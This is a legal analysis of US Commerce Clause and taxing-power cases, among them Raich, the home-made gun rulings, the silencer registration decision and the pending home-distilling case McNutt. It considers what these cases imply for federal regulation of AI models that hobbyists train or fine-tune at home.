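The government won the first important test after *Sebelius*, *Taylor v. United States* (2016). David Taylor belonged to a Virginia gang that robbed drug dealers in their homes. In two robberies, the gang took some jewelry, $40, cell phones and one marijuana cigarette. Prosecutors charged Taylor under the Hobbs Act, which covers robberies that affect any commerce over which the United States has jurisdiction. The trial judge barred him from showing that the dealers sold only marijuana grown in Virginia.

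Justice Samuel Alito, writing for seven of the eight justices then on the Court, called the answer a matter of simple logic. Under *Raich*, Congress can regulate even the local marijuana trade. A robber who tries to take a dealer's drugs or drug money therefore affects commerce that Congress can regulate, and prosecutors need not prove an interstate effect in each case. Alito limited the ruling to robberies aimed at drug dealers, and Taylor had not asked the Court to reconsider *Raich*. The decision still shows how far aggregation can extend once Congress can regulate a market, since the robberies were the kind of violent local crime at issue in *Morrison*.

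Thomas, the only dissenter, would have required proof that the robbery itself affected interstate commerce. He objected that the majority had relieved prosecutors of proving an element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

More recently, businesses have challenged the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021 to combat money laundering. The Act required many small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. The Buckeye Institute, an Ohio think tank, argued in a brief that the Act reached companies because of their "mere existence", whether or not they did any business. The challengers in *Texas Top Cop Shop v. Blanche* included a family dairy, a local political party and the trade federation that had sued over health insurance, according to the Center for Individual Rights' *Small Business Owners Ask Supreme Court to Hear Challenge to Orwellian Law*.

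A Texas district court blocked the Act in December 2024, and the Supreme Court put that order on hold in January 2025, as Texas Top Cop Shop's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari Before Judgment* (2026) recounts. The Treasury suspended the duty for domestic companies two months later. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, then paused the case to wait for a final rule.

The Eleventh Circuit upheld the Corporate Transparency Act in a parallel case on December 16, 2025. It held that Congress was regulating economic activity because the Act was "directed at the ownership and maintenance of corporations", as quoted in WICPA's *Corporate Transparency Act, source of BOI reporting mandate, held constitutional* (2025). This is a broad use of "economic", but people use corporations mostly for business. The court's reasoning would not easily extend to a duty to register a model that a hobbyist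 trained and keeps on a home computer.

On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear either case, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026). The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) had announced in August that American companies would never have to report, and the government had told the justices that the new rule might make the challenge moot. The Act has not been repealed, however, and nearly two dozen states have since sued to undo the exemption, according to Law360's *AGs Sue To Block Treasury Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting*, so the constitutional question could return.

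*Canna Provisions v. Bondi* was a more direct challenge to *Raich*. Four Massachusetts marijuana businesses, which grew or sold the drug entirely within the state and under its laws, argued that the federal ban could no longer reach them. As businesses, unlike Raich and Monson, they could hardly deny that their activity was economic. Their best argument was that the federal scheme had changed so much since 2005 that it no longer depended on banning local marijuana.

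The challengers lost in the First Circuit, and on December 15, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear their case (MJBizDaily, *US Supreme Court rejects federal marijuana prohibition challenge*, 2025). No justice published a dissent (Harris Sliwoski, *Canna Provisions v. Bondi*). The refusal was not a ruling on the merits, but it means that fewer than four justices voted to hear a case asking the Court to reconsider *Raich*.

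### What the sitting justices have written

Thomas, the only justice from *Raich* still on the Court, has kept up his objections. In 2021, the Court declined to hear *Standing Akimbo v. United States*, a Colorado marijuana dispensary's challenge to a tax investigation. Thomas wrote separately that federal policy had become a "half-in, half-out regime" that both tolerated and forbade local marijuana. Congress, for example, had for years barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana programs. Thomas reasoned that if the government no longer tried to stamp out the national market, it might no longer need to prohibit local growing.

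His argument implies that if Congress can regulate a home activity because exempting it would undercut a comprehensive scheme, that power could weaken as Congress and the executive branch create exemptions of their own. Changes in federal marijuana policy since 2021 have given his argument more support. In 2026 the government moved some marijuana products to a less restrictive schedule, a change that the justices mentioned in *United States v. Hemani* (2026).

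A federal law bans unlawful drug users from possessing guns "in or affecting commerce". Ali Hemani, a Texan who used marijuana about every other day, faced up to 15 years in prison under it for keeping a gun at home. The Supreme Court held that his prosecution violated the Second Amendment. Nobody had raised the commerce power, but Justice Thomas argued in a solo concurrence that the ban probably exceeded it.

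Prosecutors had alleged only that Hemani's gun had once traveled in interstate commerce, which was enough under a 1977 decision interpreting similar wording. Thomas gave the example of a North Carolina man whose gun was made in North Carolina. The courts upheld his conviction because somebody else had taken the gun out of the state and brought it back.

Thomas argued that the ban fit none of the three categories of the commerce power. Hemani was not using a channel of interstate commerce, since the gun had arrived long before. His possession posed no risk to goods or people moving between states. And merely possessing a gun was not economic activity, so under *Lopez* and *Morrison* the government could not rely on its aggregate effects. In his view, proof that the gun had once crossed a state line was not enough. Rehnquist had thought such a requirement useful in *Lopez* if it ensured that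 the possession itself affected commerce, and a past crossing is little evidence of that. Thomas had made the same objection in a 2011 case about body armor, noting that the government had conceded its theory would let Congress ban possession of french fries that had been offered for sale across state lines.

Thomas explained in a footnote why *Raich* did not rescue the gun ban. He treated *Raich* as covering federal rules on local activity that Congress needs to regulate an interstate market in the same commodity. In his view, Congress had disarmed drug users to prevent local violence, not to control the market in guns, and keeping guns from dangerous people had no rational relationship to any interstate market. If Congress, purely for public safety, forbade certain people to run certain AI models, Thomas would probably treat the rule like the gun ban. Congress might avoid that result by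 controlling the making and sale of models, even if its motive was safety. It passed the drug laws to protect health, but did so by controlling the supply of drugs.

Thomas's view is not the law. Appeals courts have repeatedly upheld the gun ban, and by his count no one has won relief in the Supreme Court on a Commerce Clause challenge in 26 years. That period includes *Sebelius*, where five justices found that Congress had exceeded the commerce power but the Court upheld the payment as a tax.

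Roberts and Alito have each supported limits, though less consistently. As an appeals judge in 2003, Roberts questioned whether protecting a "hapless toad" that never left California could count as regulating interstate commerce, and in *Sebelius* he wrote the opinion that set the Court's most recent limit on the commerce power. Alito, also as an appeals judge, would have struck down a federal ban on possessing machine guns. He signed the joint dissent in *Sebelius*, but he also wrote *Taylor*, which extended the consequences of *Raich*. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan would have upheld the duty to buy insurance under the commerce power, and both joined *Taylor*.

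The refusals to hear cases and Thomas's lone concurrence don't show how the newer justices would vote on *Raich*. They may have to say more in the home-distilling case.

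## What do the cases on home-made guns show?

For three decades, lower courts have applied *Lopez*, and later *Raich*, to guns, including some built at home. A home-made gun is a little like a fine-tuned model, since its owner assembles it from things made elsewhere and can keep it or pass it on. The gun cases also show what can happen when Congress relies on its taxing power instead of its commerce power, as it did in the first major federal gun law.

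### Makers and sellers

The Gun Control Act of 1968 mainly regulates people in the gun business. Anyone who makes guns for sale as a business needs a federal license and has to put a serial number on each gun. Licensed dealers must keep records and check buyers' backgrounds. Under federal law, someone who makes an ordinary rifle or pistol for personal use needs no license and can leave off the serial number.

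Other federal rules do apply to home makers. Felons and certain other people may not possess guns. Nobody may make a gun that metal detectors cannot pick up, and since 1986 private citizens have not been allowed to possess newly made machine guns. The National Firearms Act of 1934 also covers machine guns, along with short-barreled rifles and shotguns, silencers, grenades and a few other weapons. For most of the Act's history, anyone who wanted to make one had to apply to the government, send in fingerprints and a photograph, pay a $200 tax and wait for approval. In *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*, Judge James Wesley Hendrix of the Northern District of Texas noted that the Act applied equally to a gun made at home and one shipped to a buyer in another state.

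As more guns without serial numbers turned up at crime scenes, the government regulated the suppliers. Police asked it to trace about 1,600 such guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that treats some kits of gun parts as firearms, so their sellers need licenses and must run background checks on buyers. The Supreme Court rejected a facial challenge to the rule, 7–2, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch described a "Buy Build Shoot" kit that a novice had turned into a gun in 21 minutes.

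The dispute in *VanDerStok* was about the meaning of the 1968 Act, so the Court did not consider the limits of the commerce power. The rule at issue left people free to build guns for themselves. Congress could treat open-weight models the same way, by putting duties on the sites that distribute them but not on the people who run them.

### Rybar and the machine-gun ban

The 1986 ban on machine guns reaches people who build one and keep it. It makes possession a crime, except for guns lawfully owned before the ban, and prosecutors do not have to prove any link to interstate commerce. After the Supreme Court struck down the school-gun ban in *Lopez*, several defendants argued that the machine-gun ban was invalid for the same reasons.

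One of them was Raymond Rybar, a licensed dealer who sold two submachine guns to the same man at a Pennsylvania gun show in April 1992. One gun was Chinese and the other had belonged to the US military. Rybar pleaded guilty to possessing them, on condition that he could still challenge the ban, and got 18 months in prison.

Chief Judge Dolores Sloviter (1996), in *United States of America v. Raymond Rybar, Jr*, upheld the ban on possessing machine guns for two of the three judges on a Third Circuit panel. Congress had made no findings about commerce when it passed the ban, so she relied on its 1968 findings about the interstate gun trade. She thought a general ban on one type of gun could affect the national gun market, because forbidding possession reduced demand and therefore trade, while a ban covering only the areas around schools was unlikely to. She compared the machine gun ban with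 the limits on home-grown wheat in *Wickard*.

Sloviter assumed that most illegal possession would follow a sale, as it had with Rybar's customer, and that Congress did not have in mind owners who converted their own rifles. She quoted another 1996 case, in which the Seventh Circuit dealt with home manufacture more directly. That court held that Congress could reach machine guns made at home because Congress was trying to freeze the number of legal ones at the 1986 level.

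Alito, then an appeals judge, asked in dissent whether *Lopez* was "a constitutional freak". He saw no reason why possessing a gun near a school was less economic than possessing one elsewhere. If an effect on the market for a product were enough, he wrote, Congress could ban possession of "just about anything", because nearly everything has an interstate market. He gave more weight to the argument that privately held machine guns make serious crimes easier, but nobody had produced evidence of how much. The 1968 findings were about guns that moved between states, and he wanted evidence about guns that didn't.

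Alito also wrote that Congress could repair the ban by adding a jurisdictional element, and that findings by Congress or evidence from the executive branch might be enough too. Sloviter replied that courts could not make the other branches "play Show and Tell". *Raich* later supported her view, since it required only a rational basis. Still, a drafter who wanted a rule on home-made models to survive a skeptical court might reasonably follow Alito's suggestions.

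### How the Ninth Circuit changed its mind

Robert Stewart sold kits for .50-caliber rifles, which he advertised on the internet and in a gun magazine. An ATF agent bought one and obtained a warrant to search his home. Agents found 31 guns there, including five machine guns that Stewart had machined and assembled himself. Prosecutors won one conviction for possessing guns as a felon and five for possessing machine guns.

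In 2003 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, threw out Stewart's five machine-gun convictions. Judge Alex Kozinski reasoned that Stewart had bought only legal parts, so he had not increased demand for anything illegal. There was also no evidence that Stewart would have bought a machine gun if he couldn't build one. *Homemade Guns and Homegrown Pot*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, praised the court for making a serious effort to define the limits of the commerce power.

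After *Raich*, the Supreme Court set that decision aside and told the Ninth Circuit to think again. Kozinski (2006), in *United States v. Stewart*, then upheld the convictions. His two opinions, about the same guns and the same statute, differ on these points:

| Issue | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Class of activities | Stewart's own machine guns | All home-made machine guns made within a state |
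| Effect on the market | No evidence that Stewart would otherwise have bought one | Congress could rationally believe that home-made guns affect supply and demand |
| Place in the gun laws | A sharp break from earlier laws, much like the ban in *Lopez* | Part of a comprehensive scheme |
| No findings and no jurisdictional element | Counted against the ban | No obstacle |
| Possession as an activity | Not economic | Still not economic in itself, but no obstacle |

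The wider class mattered most because, once the court was considering every home-made machine gun, what Stewart would have bought was irrelevant. Kozinski wrote that when Congress regulates an interstate market it is "entitled to break a few intrastate eggs". He described the market for machine guns as established and lucrative, citing earlier court decisions but no figures. That would probably not have been enough in 2003, but it was enough under the rational basis test.

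Stewart also pointed out that only some of the parts of his guns had crossed state lines. Kozinski called this irrelevant, because Raich's marijuana and Filburn's wheat had never crossed state lines at all. Someone who trains a small model from scratch (case 3) would therefore gain little by showing that only the graphics card came from another state.

Stewart's guns were also unusual, and ATF's own experts had called one of them a unique type of firearm. An outside brief argued that a hand-tooled gun did not pose the same risk of entering the market as wheat or marijuana. Kozinski answered that fungibility is a matter of degree. Buyers care whether a machine gun works, so a home-made one is an economic substitute for a commercial one even if its design is unique. By the same reasoning, a private fine-tune (case 2) could be a substitute for a commercial model even though no other model has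 the same weights. A court would still need a rational basis for thinking that such models affect the market.

The machine-gun ban also came almost twenty years after the Gun Control Act. Kozinski saw no problem with that, because Congress may start with light regulation and fill the gaps later. Congress could therefore first regulate the companies that release models and add home users later, without having to justify the addition as a stand-alone law.

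In *Stewart*, Kozinski could not treat gun rights as a special concern requiring specific findings, because the Ninth Circuit then held that the Second Amendment gave individuals no rights. The Supreme Court held otherwise in 2008. A man convicted of turning a rifle into a machine gun later argued that *Stewart* no longer applied, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed and held that the Second Amendment does not protect "dangerous and unusual" weapons, according to a case summary from Willamette University (2012). Someone prosecuted for running a language model might do better with a similar argument, since free speech was the example of a special concern that Justice Stevens gave in *Raich*.

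### Laws that tried to keep federal rules out

In 2009 Montana declared that guns made and kept in the state were beyond Congress's power over interstate commerce, as long as they were stamped "Made in Montana". Gary Marbut, who wrote the law, planned to make and sell a .22-caliber rifle called the Montana Buckaroo without a federal license. Judge Richard Clifton wrote in *Montana Shooting Sports Ass'n v. Holder* (2013) that several hundred Montanans had offered to buy one, but would not buy it from a licensed maker. Annenberg Classroom's *Montana Firearms Freedom Act* lists eight more states that had passed similar laws by 2014.

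Marbut sued for a ruling that federal law did not apply to him, and lost. In *Mont. Shooting Sports Ass'n v. Holder* (2013), the Ninth Circuit followed *Raich* and *Stewart*. It held that Congress could rationally conclude that unlicensed guns made in Montana would reach the interstate market, so federal law applied to the Buckaroo and overrode the state law. Judge Carlos Bea agreed that Marbut needed a license but thought the court did not need to rule on the state law. The State of Montana (2014) asked the Supreme Court to require closer scrutiny of rules on local products that are not fungible and have no obvious effect on an interstate market. The Court had already denied a separate petition from Marbut and his allies in *Mont. Shooting Sports Ass'n v. Holder* (2014).

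The Ninth Circuit's decision goes beyond *Stewart* by applying *Raich* to a .22 rifle, a lawful product with a lawful national market. It therefore counts against the argument, made by some lawyers, that *Raich* should be confined to contraband. But Marbut wanted to sell his rifles, so the court did not have to consider someone who builds a rifle to keep. Federal licensing rules do not cover that person anyway.

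Kansas passed its own law in 2013. Shane Cox, who ran an army-surplus store in Chanute, posted a copy near a display case of silencers he had made. Jeremy Kettler bought one and praised it on Facebook. Neither man had registered anything under the National Firearms Act. A jury convicted both, and the trial judge gave them probation, partly because they had relied on the Kansas law.

Judge Gregory Phillips (2018), in *United States v. Cox*, affirmed the silencer convictions for the Tenth Circuit without deciding whether the Kansas law was valid. That law claimed to exempt local guns from federal rules made under the commerce power, but he upheld the National Firearms Act as a tax, so it didn't matter how large the market was or whether the silencers stayed in Kansas.

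### When the tax disappeared

The precedent for treating the Act as a tax was *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937). A gun dealer who had not paid the Act's yearly dealer tax, then $200, argued that the tax was a penalty meant to suppress the trade in certain guns. The Supreme Court answered that every tax regulates to some degree, and that a tax does not become invalid because it discourages what it taxes. The Court also found the Act's registration rules valid because they helped the government collect the tax.

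On July 4, 2025, President Trump signed a budget law that cut the tax on making or transferring silencers, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and some miscellaneous weapons from $200 (or $5 for some transfers) to zero, starting in 2026. Congress kept the $200 tax on machine guns and on grenades and other "destructive devices", the yearly tax on gun businesses, and the registration rules. Gun owners, gun companies and 15 states argued that registration rules written to help collect a tax could not remain in force once that tax was gone.

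On August 5, 2026, Hendrix agreed, ruling in the Northern District of Texas that a tax has to raise some revenue and that the taxes on these weapons no longer did. The government argued that registration still helped it collect the yearly tax on gun businesses, since someone who kept making silencers might be running an unregistered business. Hendrix noted that in 2025 ATF had rejected only 691 applications over problems with the business tax, out of about 2.2 million transfers, or 0.03 percent. If such a slight connection were enough, he reasoned, Congress could put a $1 tax on grocers and then demand fingerprints from anyone who wanted to possess broccoli.

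He took his test for what is "necessary and proper" from the Fifth Circuit's decision on home distilling, which the Supreme Court is now reviewing. This part of his reasoning could lose its legal basis if the justices adopt a looser test.

### Could the commerce power have saved the rules?

The government also argued that the rules were valid under the commerce power. Hendrix refused to consider whether Congress could have enacted them under that power because, in his view, a court can uphold a law only under a power that Congress invoked. Congress had invoked only the taxing power.

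Hendrix had a good deal of evidence. The Act is part of the tax code, and its preamble calls it a law to tax guns. Two of its provisions mention interstate or imported guns, but the disputed ones do not. Four years later, Congress passed a separate gun law openly based on its commerce power. He added that in 1934 a law like this would almost certainly have seemed unconstitutional under the commerce power, because the Court took its broad view of that power only later, in cases such as *Wickard*.

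The main obstacle was *Woods v. Miller* (1948), in which the Supreme Court upheld rent control after the Second World War. The Court wrote that a law's constitutionality "does not depend on recitals of the power which it undertakes to exercise". Hendrix read this to mean that Congress need not name the power it is using, but a court must be able to tell which one it used. In *Woods*, he noted, Congress had plainly relied on its war power.

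That describes *Woods* accurately, but the case does not settle the question. The justices had identified the power Congress was using and found it sufficient, so they did not have to decide whether a court may uphold a law under some other power when the first one is insufficient.

*Sebelius* is harder to fit with Hendrix's view. Congress had called the payment for going without health insurance a penalty and had tied the duty to buy insurance to interstate commerce, yet Roberts upheld the payment as a tax. Hendrix pointed out that Roberts had first checked that the payment looked and worked like a tax. But a court that checked the National Firearms Act in a similar way might find that its rules work like commercial regulation, since they govern making and selling goods. Hendrix answered that the Act's references to transfers had to be read as part of a tax law.

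The lack of commerce wording in the disputed rules is also weak evidence. The 1986 machine-gun ban has no such wording, and Alito complained in *Rybar* that Congress had never identified the power behind it. Appeals courts still upheld the ban under the commerce power. Under Hendrix's approach, the ban must differ from the disputed rules because it belongs to the Gun Control Act, which has a history of regulating commerce.

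He also had to deal with a 1994 Fifth Circuit decision, *United States v. Ardoin*, which said that the National Firearms Act could be upheld under either power. He called that statement an aside and held that *Lopez* had overtaken it anyway. An appeals court might well have disagreed. In Georgetown Law's *Silencer Shop v. ATF Amicus* (2025), the Act's defenders argued that the commerce power was a valid basis for it and that the 2025 amendments were severable, which would have let the judge strike down the tax cut and keep the rules.

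Hendrix did not hold that Congress lacks the power to regulate home-made silencers. He said that *Lopez* supported the plaintiffs on the possession of guns, but he left it to Congress to repair the Act. A new law regulating silencers as part of the national gun market would raise the question he avoided, and in the Ninth Circuit *Stewart* would be a strong precedent for upholding the law.

### The government gives up

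Hendrix limited his order to the plaintiffs, their members and their customers. It took effect on August 13, after the Justice Department did not appeal within the seven-day deadline (White, 2026, *Texas court order kicks in striking federal rules on silencers*, Associated Press). Members of Congress had urged the department not to appeal, claiming in a letter that the ruling matched the position Congress took when it cut the tax (Office of Senator Daines, 2026). But the law that cut the tax kept the registration rules.

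On October 9 the department also stopped enforcing the rules against people outside the case, according to ABC News' *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (2026). It made an exception for buyers in about 15 states whose own laws require the federal process. Machine guns and destructive devices must still be registered, and buyers of the other weapons must still pass a background check.

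The ruling is unusual because federal courts almost never strike down an act of Congress for exceeding its listed powers, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. It is also a weaker precedent than the change in enforcement might suggest, because a district court's decision does not bind other judges, and without an appeal the Fifth Circuit will not review it. Congress has not repealed the rules, so a later administration could try to enforce them again against people the order does not protect.

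A similar case was already under way in Missouri. On June 1, 2026, Chief Judge Stephen Clark of the Eastern District of Missouri issued an order in *Brown v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives* (2026) listing questions for a June 25 hearing. He asked whether registration helps collect the business tax and whether it need only be "rationally related" to that goal, an easier test than the one Hendrix applied. None of his questions concerned the commerce power. Kansas, whose own law had failed to protect Cox and Kettler, was among the 15 states that won in Texas, as the Kansas Attorney General announced in *Kansas, 14 states win major federal court victory* (2026).

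### Lessons for home-made models

The gun cases extend *Raich* to things people build for themselves, but neither involved a lawful product made only for private use. The machine guns Stewart kept at home were illegal to own, and Marbut planned to sell his ordinary, lawful rifle. A hobbyist who trains a model and never shares it is making such a product, so a court would have to combine the two decisions to reach that person. It could do so without any new theory because both rest on *Raich*, but neither case required the Ninth Circuit to go that far.

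Congress has rarely asked the courts to go that far with guns, since it lets people make ordinary ones for their own use. If it wanted to go further with models, the Texas case suggests basing the statute on the commerce power from the start, with findings about the national market and a clear link to the rules for developers and distributors. A registration rule that depended only on a small tax could be struck down once a later Congress stopped collecting the tax.

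## What would the Supreme Court's home-distilling case change?

The Fifth Circuit decision that the Texas judge followed in the silencer case is now before the Supreme Court as *Department of Justice v. McNutt*. It concerns people who want to make something at home for their own use, not to sell, as many home AI users do. But the justices agreed to decide only a question about taxes, so the commerce power is not formally before them.

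### A ban on hidden stills

Federal law lets people brew beer and make wine at home, but distilling spirits there is a felony. Congress first banned stills in dwelling houses in 1866, and the current wording dates from a tax act of 1868. The ban covers any house and any shed, yard or enclosure connected with it, as well as boats and places that make beer or sell liquor. Anyone who uses a still in one of these places, or keeps one intending to use it there, faces up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the government can also take the home.

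The ban's stated purpose is to protect the tax on spirits, which is generally $13.50 per proof gallon (a gallon that is half alcohol) and applies as soon as the spirits exist. Licensed distillers must register their sites, give revenue officers keys and let them in at any hour. Officers can't easily inspect private houses that way, and small stills are easy to hide there. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) quotes the Treasury Secretary's 1866 report on "great numbers of small stills" in city garrets and cellars. A House committee estimated in 1867 that at least seven-eighths of the country's spirits had escaped the tax.

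Alt and colleagues, who represent the Ohio brewer John Ream, read that history differently. They point out that the committee mostly described fraud by large commercial distillers, who found it cheaper to bribe officers than to pay a tax of $2 a gallon, which was more than the spirits sold for. Two inspectors told the committee they had never found an illegal still in a house, although the government cites another witness who described one in a cellar. The committee reported after Congress adopted the ban in 1866, so its report can help explain only why Congress kept the ban.

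Prosecutors rarely use the ban. The latest conviction Ream could find dates from 1970. But the Treasury's alcohol bureau has obtained customers' names from makers of distilling equipment and sent those customers 8,136 warning letters, by Ream's count.

### Two decisions, eleven days apart

Scott McNutt got one of those letters in 2014. He has a permit to distill fuel alcohol in a shed 261 feet from his house, and he wants to use nearly the same process to make alcohol to drink. He sued with three other hobbyists and the Hobby Distillers Association, which claimed more than 1,300 members.

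On April 10, 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled for the home distillers. Judge Edith Jones wrote that the federal ban on home distilling is not a tax, because it raises no money, so the government had to defend it under the Necessary and Proper Clause. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), courts have asked whether a law that relies on this clause is "plainly adapted" to a legitimate end. Jones held that the ban was unnecessary because it reduces revenue, by stopping people from making spirits that the government could tax. Congress could instead license home distillers and punish those who don't pay. She also held that the ban was improper because it invaded the states' police power. She wrote that the government's reasoning would let Congress forbid home businesses and remote work, since either might hide something taxable.

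The Sixth Circuit upheld the ban in Ream's case on April 21, by two votes to one. The dissenter thought Ream had no standing to sue and did not discuss the ban's validity. Judge Raymond Kethledge agreed with Jones that the taxing power alone could not support the ban, but he thought the Necessary and Proper Clause justified it. He reasoned that stills are easier to hide in houses than at licensed distilleries, and that houses are harder to search. Congress could also have concluded that many people who drank home-made whiskey would otherwise buy taxed whiskey, so the ban would raise revenue overall. Ream had promised to pay the tax, but Kethledge noted that Ream had not offered to follow the other rules for distillers, such as giving officers his house keys.

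Kethledge's argument about drinkers closely resembles Justice Jackson's in *Wickard*, where home-grown wheat replaced wheat that farmers would have bought. In the whiskey case, the lost sale reduces federal tax revenue instead of lowering a market price.

The two judges were partly considering different people. Jones looked at hobbyists who would pay tax on their whiskey if the law let them make it, while Kethledge looked at everyone who might drink untaxed whiskey. The government has a good answer to Jones. Requiring distillers to register also discourages some taxable distilling, but nobody thinks that makes registration invalid.

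She also relied on *United States v. Dewitt* (1869), where the Court struck down a ban on selling certain lamp oils. The government had defended that ban as a way to increase sales of other, taxed oils. But Congress did not tax the banned oils, whereas it does tax spirits, wherever people make them. The Court in *Dewitt* distinguished the rules on distilling for that reason.

Jones has the stronger argument about limits. Kethledge answered that his ruling was "factbound" because it rested on a history of evasion as old as the country, and that alcohol is "sui generis", or one of a kind. By his reasoning, Congress could not tax bread and then ban home baking on the theory that home bakers might not pay the tax. That limit holds as long as judges require that kind of history. If they defer to Congress about whether evasion is a problem, it is hard to see how they would reject the same claim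 about another product.

The Ohio Attorney General's *Brief of Amici Curiae State of Ohio and 14 Other States* warns that Congress could get around *Lopez* by taxing the carrying of guns near schools and then regulating it. Ohio forbids distilling without a state license and does not have to give one to a hobbyist, so Ream could win his case and still be unable to make whiskey legally. Ohio supports him because it thinks the decision whether to allow home distilling belongs to the states.

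### How necessary is "necessary"?

Both judges quoted "plainly adapted", but they differed in how much they deferred to Congress. Kethledge relied on *Felsenheld v. United States* (1902), which upheld a law against putting coupons in cigarette packages. In that case, the Court said Congress may make any rule for manufacturing taxed goods that is "not in itself unreasonable". Jones thought *Felsenheld* covered only rules that help officials measure or check a taxed product.

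In a footnote, she also rejected the argument that the Supreme Court had added a rational basis test to the Necessary and Proper Clause in *United States v. Comstock* (2010). In that case, the Court upheld a law that let the government confine some prisoners after their sentences ended. Jones read the decision as applying the ordinary *McCulloch* test to a law with a clear chain of connections to Congress's listed powers. The U.S. Department of Justice cites *Comstock* for the view that a law need only be "rationally related" to a legitimate end, or at most plainly adapted to it.

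Under a rational basis test, the government wins if a reasonable legislator could have believed that home stills make tax evasion easier, and the 1866 evidence is probably enough to meet that test. Under Jones's approach, judges decide for themselves whether the ban helps to collect the tax. She noted that the economics of home distilling and the government's ability to investigate have changed greatly since the nineteenth century.

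This part of the dispute could affect *Raich*, where Justice Stevens required only a rational basis and also relied on the Necessary and Proper Clause. In *Comstock*, the Court cited *Raich* on how closely a law must be connected to a listed power. If the justices now say in this whiskey tax case that the clause requires more than a rational connection, they will call into question one of the main grounds for *Raich*.

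### What the justices agreed to decide

On October 19, 2026, the Court granted the government's petition in *McNutt* (No. 26-204). The question is whether the ban on distilling in homes and certain other places is necessary and proper for carrying out Congress's power to lay and collect taxes. The Court did not agree to decide whether the commerce power supports the ban or whether to overrule *Raich*.

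The government left those issues out. In the Texas trial court, it had defended the ban under both powers, and Judge Mark Pittman rejected both defenses in 2024. He assumed that home distilling, taken as a whole, affects interstate commerce, but held that the federal alcohol statute was not comprehensive enough to justify reaching people's homes. The statute requires permits and warning labels and forbids unfair competition, but unlike the wheat quotas, it does not control how much anyone produces.

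The government did not appeal that part of the ruling, so the Fifth Circuit treated the commerce argument as forfeited, and no appeals court has reviewed Pittman's view. Pittman required more than Stevens did in *Raich*, which does not treat production limits as essential. Still, opponents of a federal AI law built on licenses and labels could make the same objection.

In Ream's case, the government at first argued on appeal only that he had no standing. The day after oral argument, the Sixth Circuit's clerk, Kelly Stephens (2025), sent the government a letter directing it to address the constitutional claims as well. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Supplemental Brief for Defendants-Appellees* (2026) relied on both the taxing power and the commerce power as interpreted in *Raich*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the ban under the taxing power and did not rule on the commerce power.

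Ream asked the Supreme Court to review both grounds and to overrule or narrow *Raich*. The U.S. Department of Justice replied in its *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) that it was "no longer advancing" the commerce argument. It asked the justices to hear *McNutt*, keep Ream's petition on hold and leave *Raich* alone.

The justices may be doing just that. They had both petitions before them at their October 16 conference and granted only *McNutt*. The docket in Ream's case (No. 26-93) showed no ruling on his petition by late November (U.S. Supreme Court, *John Ream, Petitioner v. Department of the Treasury, et al*, 2026). At the end of November, the *McNutt* docket listed no government merits brief or argument date (U.S. Supreme Court, *Department of Justice, et al., Petitioner v. Scott McNutt, et al*, 2026). The distillers' brief is due in January, so a spring argument and a decision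 by early summer seem likely.

Ream's lawyers suspect the government wants to keep *Raich* away from the justices. In The Buckeye Institute's *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, they point out that the government has stopped making the commerce argument without admitting that argument was wrong. If the tax argument fails, the government could raise the commerce argument again when Ream's case goes back to the Sixth Circuit.

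### Should the Court overrule *Raich*?

Alt and colleagues make the fullest case for overruling *Raich*. They repeat the dissenters' objections to Stevens's dictionary definition of "economics" and to his deference to Congress. They add that the word does not appear in the Constitution, and that Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote in *Morrison* that courts ultimately decide whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it.

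They add that the Court has since moved away from *Raich*. Their newest example is *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections*, decided in June 2026, which concerned a right to sue state employees for burdening religious practice. On their reading, the Court held that a law must be incidental to a listed power itself, and that advancing the policy of a statute passed under that power isn't enough. If the same rule applies to the commerce power, Stevens's argument that exempting home growers would leave a hole in the drug law may not be sufficient. But *Landor* was about Congress's power to spend money, and the Court could decide that the drug law is different because it regulates a market directly.

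Alt and colleagues say that overruling *Raich* would upset few settled expectations, because people did not make contracts or buy property in reliance on it. They also suggest that the Court could reject *Raich*'s reasoning without deciding whether the ban on home-grown marijuana is still valid.

The government has not answered these arguments, objecting only that no appeals court had considered the commerce question in either case. The U.S. Supreme Court docket lists eleven outside briefs in Ream's case, and the Goldwater Institute (2026), a libertarian group, wrote that its brief asks for review under both powers. Vox's column *The Supreme Court could legalize moonshine, and ruin everything else*, one of the few public objections, warned that *McNutt* could give the justices great power over the economy.

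This warning has some merit. If judges may reject Congress's view of how local activity affects a national market, they will decide which markets Congress can regulate effectively. The claim that few people rely on *Raich* also seems too narrow. Contracts may not depend on it, but federal drug law and the rulings in *Stewart*, the Montana rifle case and *Taylor* do. A stricter test would reopen these questions, though some of the laws might well survive.

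### Could Congress treat home computers like stills?

Suppose Congress allowed people to train or fine-tune AI models only at registered sites that inspectors could enter, because nobody can see what a home computer is doing. Like the still ban, this rule would allow the activity but restrict it to places where officials can check on it.

Graphics cards also resemble stills in having more than one use. A card can run a game or train a model, and McNutt may lawfully make fuel with his still but not whiskey. Officials could not search every house for home training, but they could ask card sellers or model-hosting sites for customers' names, as the alcohol bureau did with makers of stills.

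The government defends the ban on home stills as a way to collect the tax that distillers owe. No federal tax applies to computation, so a rule requiring AI training to take place at registered, inspected sites could not rest on the taxing power.

Pittman thought the ban on home stills would almost certainly have been valid if Congress had taxed the stills themselves by capacity, as the House committee recommended in 1867. On that view, Congress could tax graphics cards by computing capacity and then limit where people may use them for training.

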